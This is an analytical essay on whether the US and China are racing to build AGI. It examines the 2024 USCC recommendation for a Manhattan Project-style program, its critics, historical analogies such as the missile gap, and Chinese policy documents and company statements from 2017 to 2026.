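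Buchanan was speaking in late 2025 and had a strong incentive to present the controls as sound on any view of AGI, but his reasons are valid regardless of that incentive. Sullivan also wanted Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, which suggests he did not believe that only finishing first mattered.

### Inventing a technology and using it

The historical evidence that the first country to reach AGI would win for good is mixed. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not gain lasting dominance over the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States had few bombs in those years and chose not to use them against the Soviets, whereas a superintelligence might disarm a rival with few casualties. The claim of a permanent win would then depend on a capability that no earlier weapon had.

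The Gulf War is also weaker evidence than it looks. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that technology alone could not explain the coalition's tiny losses, because Iraqi forces also made serious mistakes that the technology let the coalition exploit.

Jeffrey Ding, one of the critics who said in 2023 that China was years behind, challenges the economic side of the claim in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and require many other changes before they bring large benefits. Ding argues that great powers gain most when they spread such a technology through many industries, even if another country leads in inventing it. This takes decades and depends heavily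 on a wide pool of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary work.

One of Ding's cases is the competition among industrial powers between about 1870 and 1914. The United States became the leading economic power, even though Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. If leadership in the most advanced industry decided the outcome, Germany should have come first. He attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through manufacturing, helped by common standards and broad training in mechanical engineering. American firms did not need a monopoly on the underlying inventions, since British engineers had pioneered many of the machine tools.

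Buchanan makes a similar point about war. Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany used it much more effectively at the start of the Second. By either argument, China could reach AGI second and still gain more from it, so diffusion is no reason for Americans to be complacent.

The best reply to Ding is that AI may do research and train engineers, which machine tools could not. If a shortage of skilled people limits diffusion, AI could supply much of the skill, and software spreads faster than machinery. Factories, power stations and armies would still take time to change, but perhaps much less than in 1900.

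In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe when AI progress would speed itself up. They consider a case in which AI does all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software provides more research effort, but further improvements get harder to find. Progress speeds up if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles it. As a hypothetical example, if each doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency, the next doubling of effort takes about 13% less time than the last, while at 0.8 it takes about 15% longer. Eth and Davidson thought the real number of efficiency doublings could well be above one, though a shortage of compute for experiments might still hold progress back.

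Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. This makes Aschenbrenner's second step much easier to believe than it was in 2024. It does not show how much faster research became, because programming is only part of the work and laboratories still need chips to run experiments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a petition for international tools to slow AI down if it began advancing beyond human control.

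The two views predict different things:

| | If the first to AGI wins for good | If diffusion decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading country's AI and its rival's | Grows quickly once AI does most AI research | Matters less than how widely each country uses AI |
| Economic growth | Jumps in the leading country, perhaps to tens of percent a year | Builds over decades, fastest where skills are widespread |
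| Military power | Can shift before the new AI is in wide use | Shifts to the forces that reorganise around AI |

A lead that kept growing because the leader's AI was doing better research, and that the follower could not close by copying or stealing, would be stronger evidence that the first country to reach AGI wins for good than a widening gap alone. In July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) expected the American lead to grow if technical trends held and chip controls increasingly hindered China. The lead could grow for those reasons even if AI never sped up its own development, so its growth would not be enough to prove the claim.

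In July 2026, Amodei was still asking for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the training of one model on another's output, because both were helping China develop powerful open-weight models. Two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, and with AI already writing most of Anthropic's code, the American lead had not stopped China from competing. This is some evidence against the claim that a lead of a few months is decisive. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a lead of several years, or about what would happen after a true superintelligence arrived.

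## November 2024: the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program

On 19 November 2024, six days after Chris Lehane warned of a compute gap, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Until then, most calls for an AGI race had come from essayists, investors and company executives. The Commission's support had a different kind of authority because Congress created it to give advice on China and it does not sell AI.

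The two parties' leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three of the Commission's 12 members. The Commission holds hearings and recommends laws, but Congress does not have to act on its recommendations. For USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), it held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses, and took briefings from government agencies and outside experts. All 12 members voted to approve the report.

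The unanimous vote covered the whole report, whose 32 recommendations include subjects as different as cheap parcels, capital gains tax and biotechnology. A commissioner with doubts about the AGI program could have voted for the report because of its other recommendations, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement on the program than it seems. But the commissioners did include the program among the ten recommendations they thought most important, and they listed it first, though they did not say the ten were in order.

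### What the commissioners asked for

The original Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. The government paid for it, owned the main plants and directed the research. The commissioners wanted something closer to a very large purchasing program. Under their proposal, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" priority rating.

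Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, but a company that builds a data center needs customers for much longer. If a multiyear contract commits the government to buying computing for five years, the company can borrow against that commitment.

The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that moves government orders up a supplier's queue. Most defense orders carry the lower rating, DO, and a supplier must put them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon reserves DX for a few very urgent programs, such as the mine-resistant trucks it rushed to Iraq in 2007. Suppose a factory can make ten large transformers this year, and a data center, a naval shipyard and a hospital each want five. If only the shipyard has a rating, DO, it gets five and the other two compete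 for the rest. If the data center then gets a DX rating, it and the shipyard get five each, and the hospital waits.

The rating therefore changes who gets scarce goods, but does little to produce more of them. It would also have limited force over the scarcest goods, advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design most of these chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and American law cannot require a factory in Taiwan to rearrange its work. If everything in what the commissioners called the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" had the same top rating, AI companies would again have to compete with one another for scarce goods.

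The commissioners proposed no budget, lead agency or deadline. They did not say who would own the AGI or how to keep it under control, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei had at least discussed. They asserted that the country should have such a program without estimating how much sooner it would produce AGI than the companies would on their own.

### The evidence in chapter 3

The commissioners put the recommendation at the head of chapter 3, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, which also covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. If they had evidence of a race to AGI, this is where it should be. The main points on AI are these:

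| Subject | Finding | Support | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making | China is about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips | Think tank estimate, August 2024 | 181 |
| AI chips | Huawei's 910B reaches up to 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in training language models | Huawei executive's claim | 182 |
| Compute | The US leads; China planned to add about half to its total between 2023 and 2025 | Expert opinion, official target | 188 |
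| Cloud services | Three American companies hold 67% of the world market, and three Chinese ones about 8% | Market data | 189 |
| Models | China is at least one year behind, or at least two; some of its models are close to GPT-4 | Interviews, a company chairman's remark, analysts' judgement | 194–195 |
| Researchers | Of the top 2% of AI researchers, 57% work in the US and 12% in China | Think tank data for 2022 | 198 |
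| Aims | China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to spread it through its industries | Official documents and speeches | 180 |
| Military use | The Chinese military is buying AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and intelligence work | Contract records from 2020 | 200 |

USCC documented Chinese capability much better than Wang, Altman or Lehane had. It gave a source for almost every figure, and the AI section alone has about 250 endnotes. The commissioners also reported doubts about their evidence. They quoted a CSET analysis that found Huawei's newer chip had improved less than advertised, and they noted that Chinese officials ranked their country second in compute without giving a figure for the United States.

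The three estimates of the gap in models are fairly consistent. In February 2024, more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told *The New York Times* that Chinese companies were at least a year behind in generative AI. In April, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, put the gap at two years or more. By June, analysts thought that models from Baidu and Zhipu AI roughly matched GPT-4 on some measures. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the lag on those measures was at most 15 months. The analysts also warned that the best American models were still improving, so matching GPT-4 did not mean that Chinese companies had caught up.

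Chinese researchers had published about 575,000 AI articles and Americans about 359,000, but the American articles had more citations in total. That works out to about 37 citations per American article and 15 per Chinese article. The commissioners called the number of articles a flawed measure at best, partly because of fraud and retractions in Chinese research.

Almost all of this describes an American lead. The commissioners wrote that the two countries were "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a group, which included batteries, where China was far ahead. They judged that China was unlikely to catch up on chips at scale by itself with current technology (p. 186).

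There were signs that the American lead was shrinking. In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding estimated that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. China's share of the top 2% of researchers had risen from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022. Anyone who accepted Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a year or more could be decisive had a reason to protect the American lead.

But the commissioners' evidence suggested other ways to protect it. They described how Chinese companies got around the export controls by renting restricted chips through cloud services, since a chip that stays in an American or Australian data center has not been exported. iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company on an American blacklist, was renting Nvidia's A100s this way. The commissioners also reported that Chinese developers had built much of their early progress on American open-weight models.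 None of the chapter's recommendations addresses cloud rentals or open-weight models. If both remained available to Chinese companies, a program that got American companies to AGI sooner might get Chinese companies there sooner too.

### From leading in AI to racing for AGI

There is less evidence about what China wanted. The commissioners cited the State Council's 2017 plan and the "AI+" initiative that Premier Li Qiang announced in March 2024. Li wanted to "transform traditional industries with digital technologies" and integrate those technologies into the rest of the economy. This is a policy of spreading AI, which a government could carry out with existing models. The commissioners also cited research that found China was struggling to spread AI through its universities and industry, which gives Beijing a reason to want such a policy.

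The military evidence is also limited. CSET examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020 and found 119 that clearly involved AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and 16% for maintenance and logistics. Only five were for command and control. The commissioners warned that the sample was small, unclassified and older than ChatGPT, so Chinese priorities may have changed greatly since. They also gave reasons why Chinese commanders might hold back from using AI, including the Communist Party's reluctance to give up control over military decisions and a shortage of data from real wars.

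These are serious military uses, but none of them requires AGI. The commissioners observed that military and intelligence work probably needs only a fraction of the compute that the commercial market does. If so, China could build a dangerous AI-equipped military while staying well behind in the largest models. That is a good reason to worry about Chinese drones and targeting systems, but it hardly supports reaching AGI first as the remedy.

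The commissioners wrote that whoever leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. For AI, they cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that it could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. But McKinsey was estimating what businesses would gain from using generative AI, which they can do whether or not their country invented it, so the figure isn't evidence that leading in AI would tip the balance of power.

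In the chapter's 67 pages before the endnotes, the term AGI appears only in the recommendation, on page 171. The commissioners describe no Chinese AGI program, budget or deadline, and quote no Chinese official or company on the subject. They could have found some evidence, since at least one Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek, had openly named AGI as its goal that summer. They discuss Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu AI, but not DeepSeek.

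### Helberg and the price of parity

Chapter 3 drew on a February 2024 hearing, published as USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). One of the hearing's three panels was titled "China's Race to Transform its Military Through AI and Quantum". The commissioners cited the hearing's witnesses on AI-written propaganda, Chinese state investment funds, quantum sensors and drug development, but not on AGI.

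Jacob Helberg, who chaired the hearing with fellow commissioner Michael Wessel, also did not mention AGI in his opening statement, but he came close when he called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle, from finding a flaw in an enemy's software to spotting tanks in a satellite image. He then argued that "parity means the West is losing" because China has about four times as many people as the United States. If its workers became as productive as Americans, he said, its economy could be four times as large, and perhaps its military too.

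The arithmetic is right, but parity in productivity is very different from parity in AI models. Even if a Chinese company released the best model in the world tomorrow, the average Chinese farm, shop and factory would still produce much less per worker than its American counterpart. To catch up, China would have to spread many technologies through its whole economy, which is Ding's subject. Helberg's own example supports this reading. He said technology was the reason Israel has a larger economy than Nigeria with less than a twentieth of the people, but Israel did not get rich by inventing one decisive machine first.

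On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. The case for the program relied on this claim about China's intent, because without a Chinese race the United States had much less reason to treat AGI as a wartime emergency. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, so the basis for his claim, like Wang's, deserves scrutiny.

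### Lovely's critique

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely asked him that the same day and got no reply. Lovely had searched the report for evidence that China was racing to build AGI and found a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. He thought Helberg's remark would do more harm than the report, because a 300-word Reuters story had quoted it without challenge and far more people would read that story than a document of nearly 800 pages.

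Lovely is right on the main point. Chapter 3 supports the claim that China wants to lead the world in AI, which is different from the claim that China is rushing to build AGI. Lovely added that he was not ruling out that possibility.

He also tried to show that the 2017 plan had modest aims. Its 2030 target for the core AI industry was 1 trillion renminbi, or about $190 billion in 2024 dollars by his reckoning. That was only a little above a market forecast he cited, which put China's AI market at $155 billion in 2030 and America's at $224 billion. The comparison weakens the claim that the plan was a bid for world domination, but it is little evidence about whether China was pursuing AGI. The plan also set a target ten times as large for related industries, and a research program need not have any sales, so it might not appear in market figures at all.

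Lovely wrongly wrote that the whole report had 344 endnotes, when Chapter 3 alone has 626. The numbering restarts in each chapter, so he may have mistaken the last number in one chapter for the total. The error makes the report look less well sourced than it is, but it doesn't affect his argument, because none of the notes on AI supports a claim about a Chinese AGI program.

He listed several technical errors too, and most of them check out:

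- The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a model called GPT-3.5. Lovely counted several uses in the report, of which one is in chapter 3.
- They called OpenAI "a closed model". OpenAI is a company.
- They wrote that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text", which means nothing.
- They confused ChatGPT, the product, with the models behind it. This complaint is weaker, because in at least one place they were repeating a comparison that Baidu had made.

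The commissioners also made an arithmetic slip that he did not list. They counted 33, 28 and 22 data center clusters outside China for China's three largest cloud companies, which adds up to 83, but gave the total as 81.

A reader who replied to Lovely thought this was nitpicking, since people can get a product's name wrong and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. That objection is fair, and "ChatGPT-3" has no bearing on whether China is five years behind in chips. Lovely answered that a commission whose first recommendation is an AI arms race should have had someone who knew the subject read the draft. That is also fair, but it is more a reason to check the report than to reject it.

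One of the errors he found does affect the proposal. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people meets the first half of this definition but not the second, so Congress could hardly write a contract for AGI without choosing between them. For example, an AI might do the work of a competent accountant, lawyer or programmer, but not of the best physicist alive. The program may then have succeeded under the first half, and its suppliers could give up their priority over hospitals and shipyards, but under the second the race would continue, perhaps for many years.

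### What the missing evidence is worth

The same reader's stronger objection was that a public plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in late 2024, after ChatGPT had changed almost everyone's views. If Beijing had decided to race, it had probably done so recently and would have no reason to announce it. The reader doubted that China was racing yet, but feared that an American program could prompt it to start.

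Lovely accepted that the plan was old and that official statements deserve suspicion, but he found it fairly convincing that a commission with every reason to find evidence of a Chinese race had not produced any. The strength of that argument depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up if the race was real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a Chinese AGI program exists, and that the commissioners would have reported signs of a real program 60% of the time and false signs 5% of the time if there was none. After reading a report with no such signs, that person should lower the estimate to about 30%. If the program was so secret that the commissioners would have reported signs of it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 46%.

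The second set of numbers may be more accurate, because the commissioners surveyed Chinese chips, cloud services, models, data, researchers and weapons in detail but do not seem to have looked for an AGI program in particular. The lack of evidence seriously weakens the recommendation, which needed support and had none, but it is only modest evidence that no such program existed.

Helberg could also have had classified grounds for his claim. USCC says the commissioners received classified briefings, including some from the intelligence agencies, and put what they learned in the public report or, where appropriate, in a classified annex. The briefing topics they gave as examples include Taiwan, Hong Kong, European views of China and Chinese overhead surveillance, but not AI. That list was not complete, so the briefings could also have covered AI.

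Still, the public cannot give much weight to evidence it has not seen, and Helberg did not claim to have any. Intelligence officials reportedly checked a similar claim that Altman made in 2017 and found nothing to support it, but a Chinese program could have started in the seven years since.

### The missile gap

Lovely compared the Commission's case to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. John F. Kennedy used the claim in his 1960 presidential campaign, and it helped to justify a large American build-up. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the claim was false. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, and the United States had dozens.

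The two cases are most alike in how the argument works. In both, people in official positions described a rival's effort that the public could not check, and asked for an expensive program in response. The history also weakens the appeal to secret briefings. President Eisenhower had spy plane photographs that gave him good reason to doubt the gap, but this evidence against a false claim stayed classified because publishing it would have revealed how he got it.

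The Commission's claims differ from the missile gap in two important ways. First, the missile gap was a false claim about capability, whereas the commissioners correctly reported that the United States was ahead in AI. Lehane's "compute gap" is a closer match, as Lovely noticed. Second, the commissioners lacked support for their claim about China's intent, which satellites cannot photograph. A Chinese program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide completely because satellites can photograph very large data centers, but the images would not show whether a data center was being used to train an AGI or for online retail.

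The other difference is that everyone now knows the missile gap did not exist, but in November 2024 nobody outside the Chinese government could be sure of its plans. Calling the AGI race another missile gap assumes that the claim about China will also prove false, which was the point in dispute.

The Manhattan Project may be the better comparison. American and British scientists pressed for a bomb because they feared that Germany was building one. They had little direct evidence, but the inference was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. In late 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The project continued anyway, and the Soviet Union, which had spies inside it, tested its own bomb in 1949.

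Defenders of the commissioners can reasonably argue from this that a government should not wait for proof that a rival is trying when the rival's success would be a catastrophe. But the scientists of 1939 could explain why they suspected Germany in particular of working on a bomb, and the commissioners gave no such explanation for China and AGI. The United States was also about to go to war with Germany, so it had little to lose by provoking a German program. In 2024 it was holding talks with China on AI risk, and publicly calling for a race could help start one. The Manhattan Project's history also shows that a race can continue after the reason for it is gone, and that its secrets can leak to a different rival.

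### What became of the proposal

Congress did not create the program in 2025. It took a much smaller step in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, and told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI and other AI more advanced than existing systems. The Commission's 2025 report, published in November, did not renew the call and instead asked for a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030.

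The comparison with the Manhattan Project was still in use a year later. On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI. He said the country was in a race for global technology dominance in AI, and compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The comparison was a natural one for the department, which had inherited that project's laboratories.

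But the Genesis Mission differs from the program the commissioners wanted. The order required the department to join its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform, train models on them for research, and connect them to automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. AGI was not among the goals, and suppliers got no DX rating. The mission mainly aims to apply AI to science, so it is closer to Ding's account of how countries gain from a technology than to a race to invent one. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, the department had to begin with what Congress had already given it.

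## What China's government and companies were aiming at

The commissioners had good evidence that Beijing wanted to lead the world in AI, and Helberg turned this into a race to AGI. Such substitutions are easy to make, because a claim about what China intends can mean at least three things:

1. China wants to lead the world in AI.
2. China is racing to build AGI before the United States does.
3. China would use a lead in AI to dominate other countries.

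A country can aim only to lead an industry, as South Korea does with memory chips. A government could also race to AGI purely out of fear that a rival would build it first. Or it could use cheap, ordinary AI to make other countries depend on it, without considering AGI at all.

People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. Altman cited China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 in an article about who would control the future. Andreessen linked to reports of surveillance inside China as evidence that China sought dominance abroad.

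Hardly anyone disputes that China wants to lead in AI. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's group of about two dozen top officials, that AI was "a key strategic lever" in global technological competition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the fullest argument that China is pursuing AGI, cites the speech.

### The official record, 2023 to 2026

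China's top leaders first used the term usually translated as AGI in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo stressed the development of AGI and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic.

The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". It can describe a machine that matches people at every intellectual task, but it also fits ChatGPT, which can both write a poem and fix a computer program, unlike a single-purpose system such as face recognition.

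A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to the Politburo meeting and explained the difference between specialised and general-purpose AI, saying the latter was in its early stages. Party newspapers often explain to officials what a new phrase means, so this favours the modest reading. ChinaTalk's believer replies that everyone was talking about human-level AI in spring 2023, so the leaders must have discussed it too. That is plausible, but it would not show that they were racing to build it.

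The phrase also predates ChatGPT. The Jamestown Foundation quotes it from the State Council's 2017 plan, where it appears in a reference to mathematical models and theory, and treats it as an early sign of the goal. But if officials were already using the phrase in 2017, its appearance in later documents is weaker evidence of a change.

The industry ministry then made AGI a focus of a funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. According to ChinaTalk, the projects aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% the size of the largest American clusters.

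Some local governments were more ambitious. The ambitious translation fits the city of Beijing's plans well. The city helped to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In May 2023 it published measures to pool computing power, open up training data and explore "new paths" to general AI, including robots and systems modelled on the brain.

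Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and hosted a national contest, and some of the winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Inner Mongolia held a contest that drew more than 120 companies. Shanghai followed with its own AGI program in April 2025. Much of this looks like provinces competing for employers, and ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the details were mostly about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

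National policy remained focused on using AI, as it had been in Li Qiang's AI+ initiative of 2024. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi addressed the Politburo on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) translates part of the title of the official report of the session as "Be Strongly Oriented Toward Applications". Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI does sound like a race, and he also asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and for chips and software that China controlled. But he wanted an advantage across the whole field, and the published account does not specify a point at which China would have won.

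The State Council issued the detailed AI+ policy that August, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It covers science, industry, consumer goods and public administration, and Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation replies that the State Council asked for AI agents and large general models throughout the economy, and calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent". This is the weakest part of its case, because a government that was not pursuing AGI would also want AI agents in its factories. The foundation argues more convincingly that Beijing sees no conflict between spreading AI and advancing it, since customers pay for better models.

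The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* acknowledges that the subject got less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

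In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan noted that the term for AGI was missing from the government's 2026 work report, and concluded that Beijing saw AGI as a longer-term goal.

Two other passages deserve more attention than the headline clause. In a list of brain research projects, the planners promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". They also call for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which a serious attempt to build AGI by the American method would need. Governments commission feasibility studies before they decide, so the call for them suggests that by early 2026 Beijing was considering such clusters but had not committed to them.

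### The case that China was not racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was near. These advisers saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also argued that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan Project-style effort. In their account, the leaders wanted growth from AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports.

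Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly told Transformer that the party had long asked what AI could do for its economic, political and social goals "five years from now". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese developers are racing, but towards efficiency, wide adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

The spending figures fit this account. In early 2025, Alibaba promised about $52 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. ChinaTalk's sceptic puts this at $17.5 billion a year, about a third of Google's capital investment in 2024. The Bank of China announced about $140 billion over five years, but that money was for the whole AI industry and for fields such as robotics and new materials. Transformer notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised roughly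 $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

These gaps are weaker evidence of intent than they look, because a company that badly wants AGI may be unable to raise the money. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Similarly, if nobody in China had built a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, American export controls could be the reason.

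The best evidence against a state-led race is how China used the chips it had, because Beijing could have chosen to use them differently. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough on paper for several clusters of that size. The chips went to many smaller sites, and a lot of them sat underused. A government in a race would probably have gathered them together, but Transformer reports no concerted attempt to do so. This evidence has limits, since many of the chips were probably unsuitable for training the largest models, and their owners needed some of them to serve customers.

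The government has since taken more control over computing. Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina's forum that the 2026 plan calls for a national network to send work to underused data centres, and for tighter limits on wasteful building by local officials. She sees this as a way to get more out of scarce chips. The network would do little for a crash program, because the chips that train a large model must exchange data constantly and work best in one place.

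### The case that it was

Several of China's leading developers say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, described research on superintelligence and an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

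Translation is less of a problem here. Wu had earlier described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, and reasoned that it would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's output. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a note on an NBC News article, describes Alibaba's position as a challenge to the view that China cares only about applications. Chinese company leaders, like American ones, have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions. They also don't all agree, and Robin Li of Baidu said that even the most powerful AI was far from AGI.

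Chinese companies can be racing to build AGI even if their government has no AGI program. The American race in 2025 was between companies. Congress had not created the Commission's program, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If OpenAI and Anthropic count as racing, then DeepSeek and Moonshot should too, even if they have much less money. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's conclusion is therefore much better supported for the Chinese state than for every Chinese laboratory.

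In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), the CSET researchers Hannas, Chang and Chou argue that the Chinese state is also involved in the pursuit of AGI, by a route that Americans tend to overlook. They describe how Wuhan is putting AI into its industry, commerce and daily life, partly so that the AI can learn from real experience and develop towards AGI. State-backed institutions see this as a step towards a national rollout.

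*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces the wider policy. Embodied AI learns by acting in the world or in a simulation, as a robot or a self-driving car does. Many Chinese scientists think that language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence because these models learn from descriptions of the world. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards published a scale for grading embodied intelligence whose final stage is AGI. If these scientists are right, an analyst who looks only for giant clusters of chips will miss the Chinese effort.

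But most of the policies that Hannas and colleagues list are about robots, which a manufacturing country with an ageing population would want anyway. In February 2025, for example, the city of Beijing planned to deploy about 10,000 robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). The evidence shows state support for research that might lead to AGI, but little sign of the urgency that would make it a race. The Washington Times (2025), which reported on the Wuhan work, found it difficult to determine how much the state spends on these routes. Hannas and colleagues recommend steps far more modest than a Manhattan Project, namely monitoring Chinese AI more closely and researching approaches beyond larger language models.

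### What China would do with a lead

China is clearly interested in using AI for war and for control at home. The defence publisher Janes reports that the 2026 plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, especially AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. The planners also want AI used in public security and internet policing, and the Wuhan project is partly meant to help the state supervise social activities.

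Even without AGI, military AI could help China coerce Taiwan or its other neighbours. Surveillance is serious for the people who live under it, but it is only indirect evidence about foreign policy, because many governments have repressed their own citizens without trying to dominate the world.

There is better evidence that China wants influence abroad. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the 2026 plan as a program for geopolitical leverage as well as growth, even though the plan puts the use of AI first. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di urges his country to use open-source AI and low prices to win commercial and political influence in third countries. His essay is advice, so it is evidence of what some people in China want but not of what the government has decided.

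China's conduct in industries it already leads may be a better guide to how it would use a lead in AI. In 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. That supports the claim that Beijing would use a lead in AI to extract concessions. Aschenbrenner feared permanent Chinese rule over other countries, a much larger claim that nothing in China's record comes close to establishing. The record cannot rule it out either, since a government's aims may grow with its power.

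### What public documents can show

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the Chinese government's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intent from public messages and successive drafts of rules. The American government's aims are often hard to work out too, even though it holds open hearings and publishes comments on its proposals.

Chinese policy documents are most useful as evidence of plans that many officials have to carry out. If the State Council wants every province to put AI into hospitals and factories, it has to tell thousands of officials and companies, so AI+ is strong evidence that Beijing wants AI in wide use. Far fewer people would need to know about a crash program to build AGI, and China developed its first atomic bomb largely in secret before testing it in 1964. The absence of AGI from AI+ therefore shows that Beijing had not told the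 bureaucracy to pursue it, but is much weaker evidence against a secret program.

Statements meant for foreigners are weaker evidence. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", and ChinaTalk's sceptic cites this as a sign that China was not racing. The believer replies that the statement was diplomacy, and is probably right to give it little weight.

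Private conversations sometimes suggest otherwise. A podcaster quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* met investors and technologists in Beijing in 2024. He got the impression that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and that there were national plans to build the data centres and produce the chips. The public cannot check this, and such plans would serve many purposes besides AGI, but a search of official documents would miss this kind of evidence.

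ChinaTalk suggested watching for a radical centralisation of resources combined with a new tone in public statements as signs of a change of course. Alibaba's tone had changed by the end of 2025, and by March 2026 the government was studying very large clusters. The evidence that China was racing was therefore somewhat stronger than when Helberg spoke in 2024, but it still fell well short of supporting his claim.

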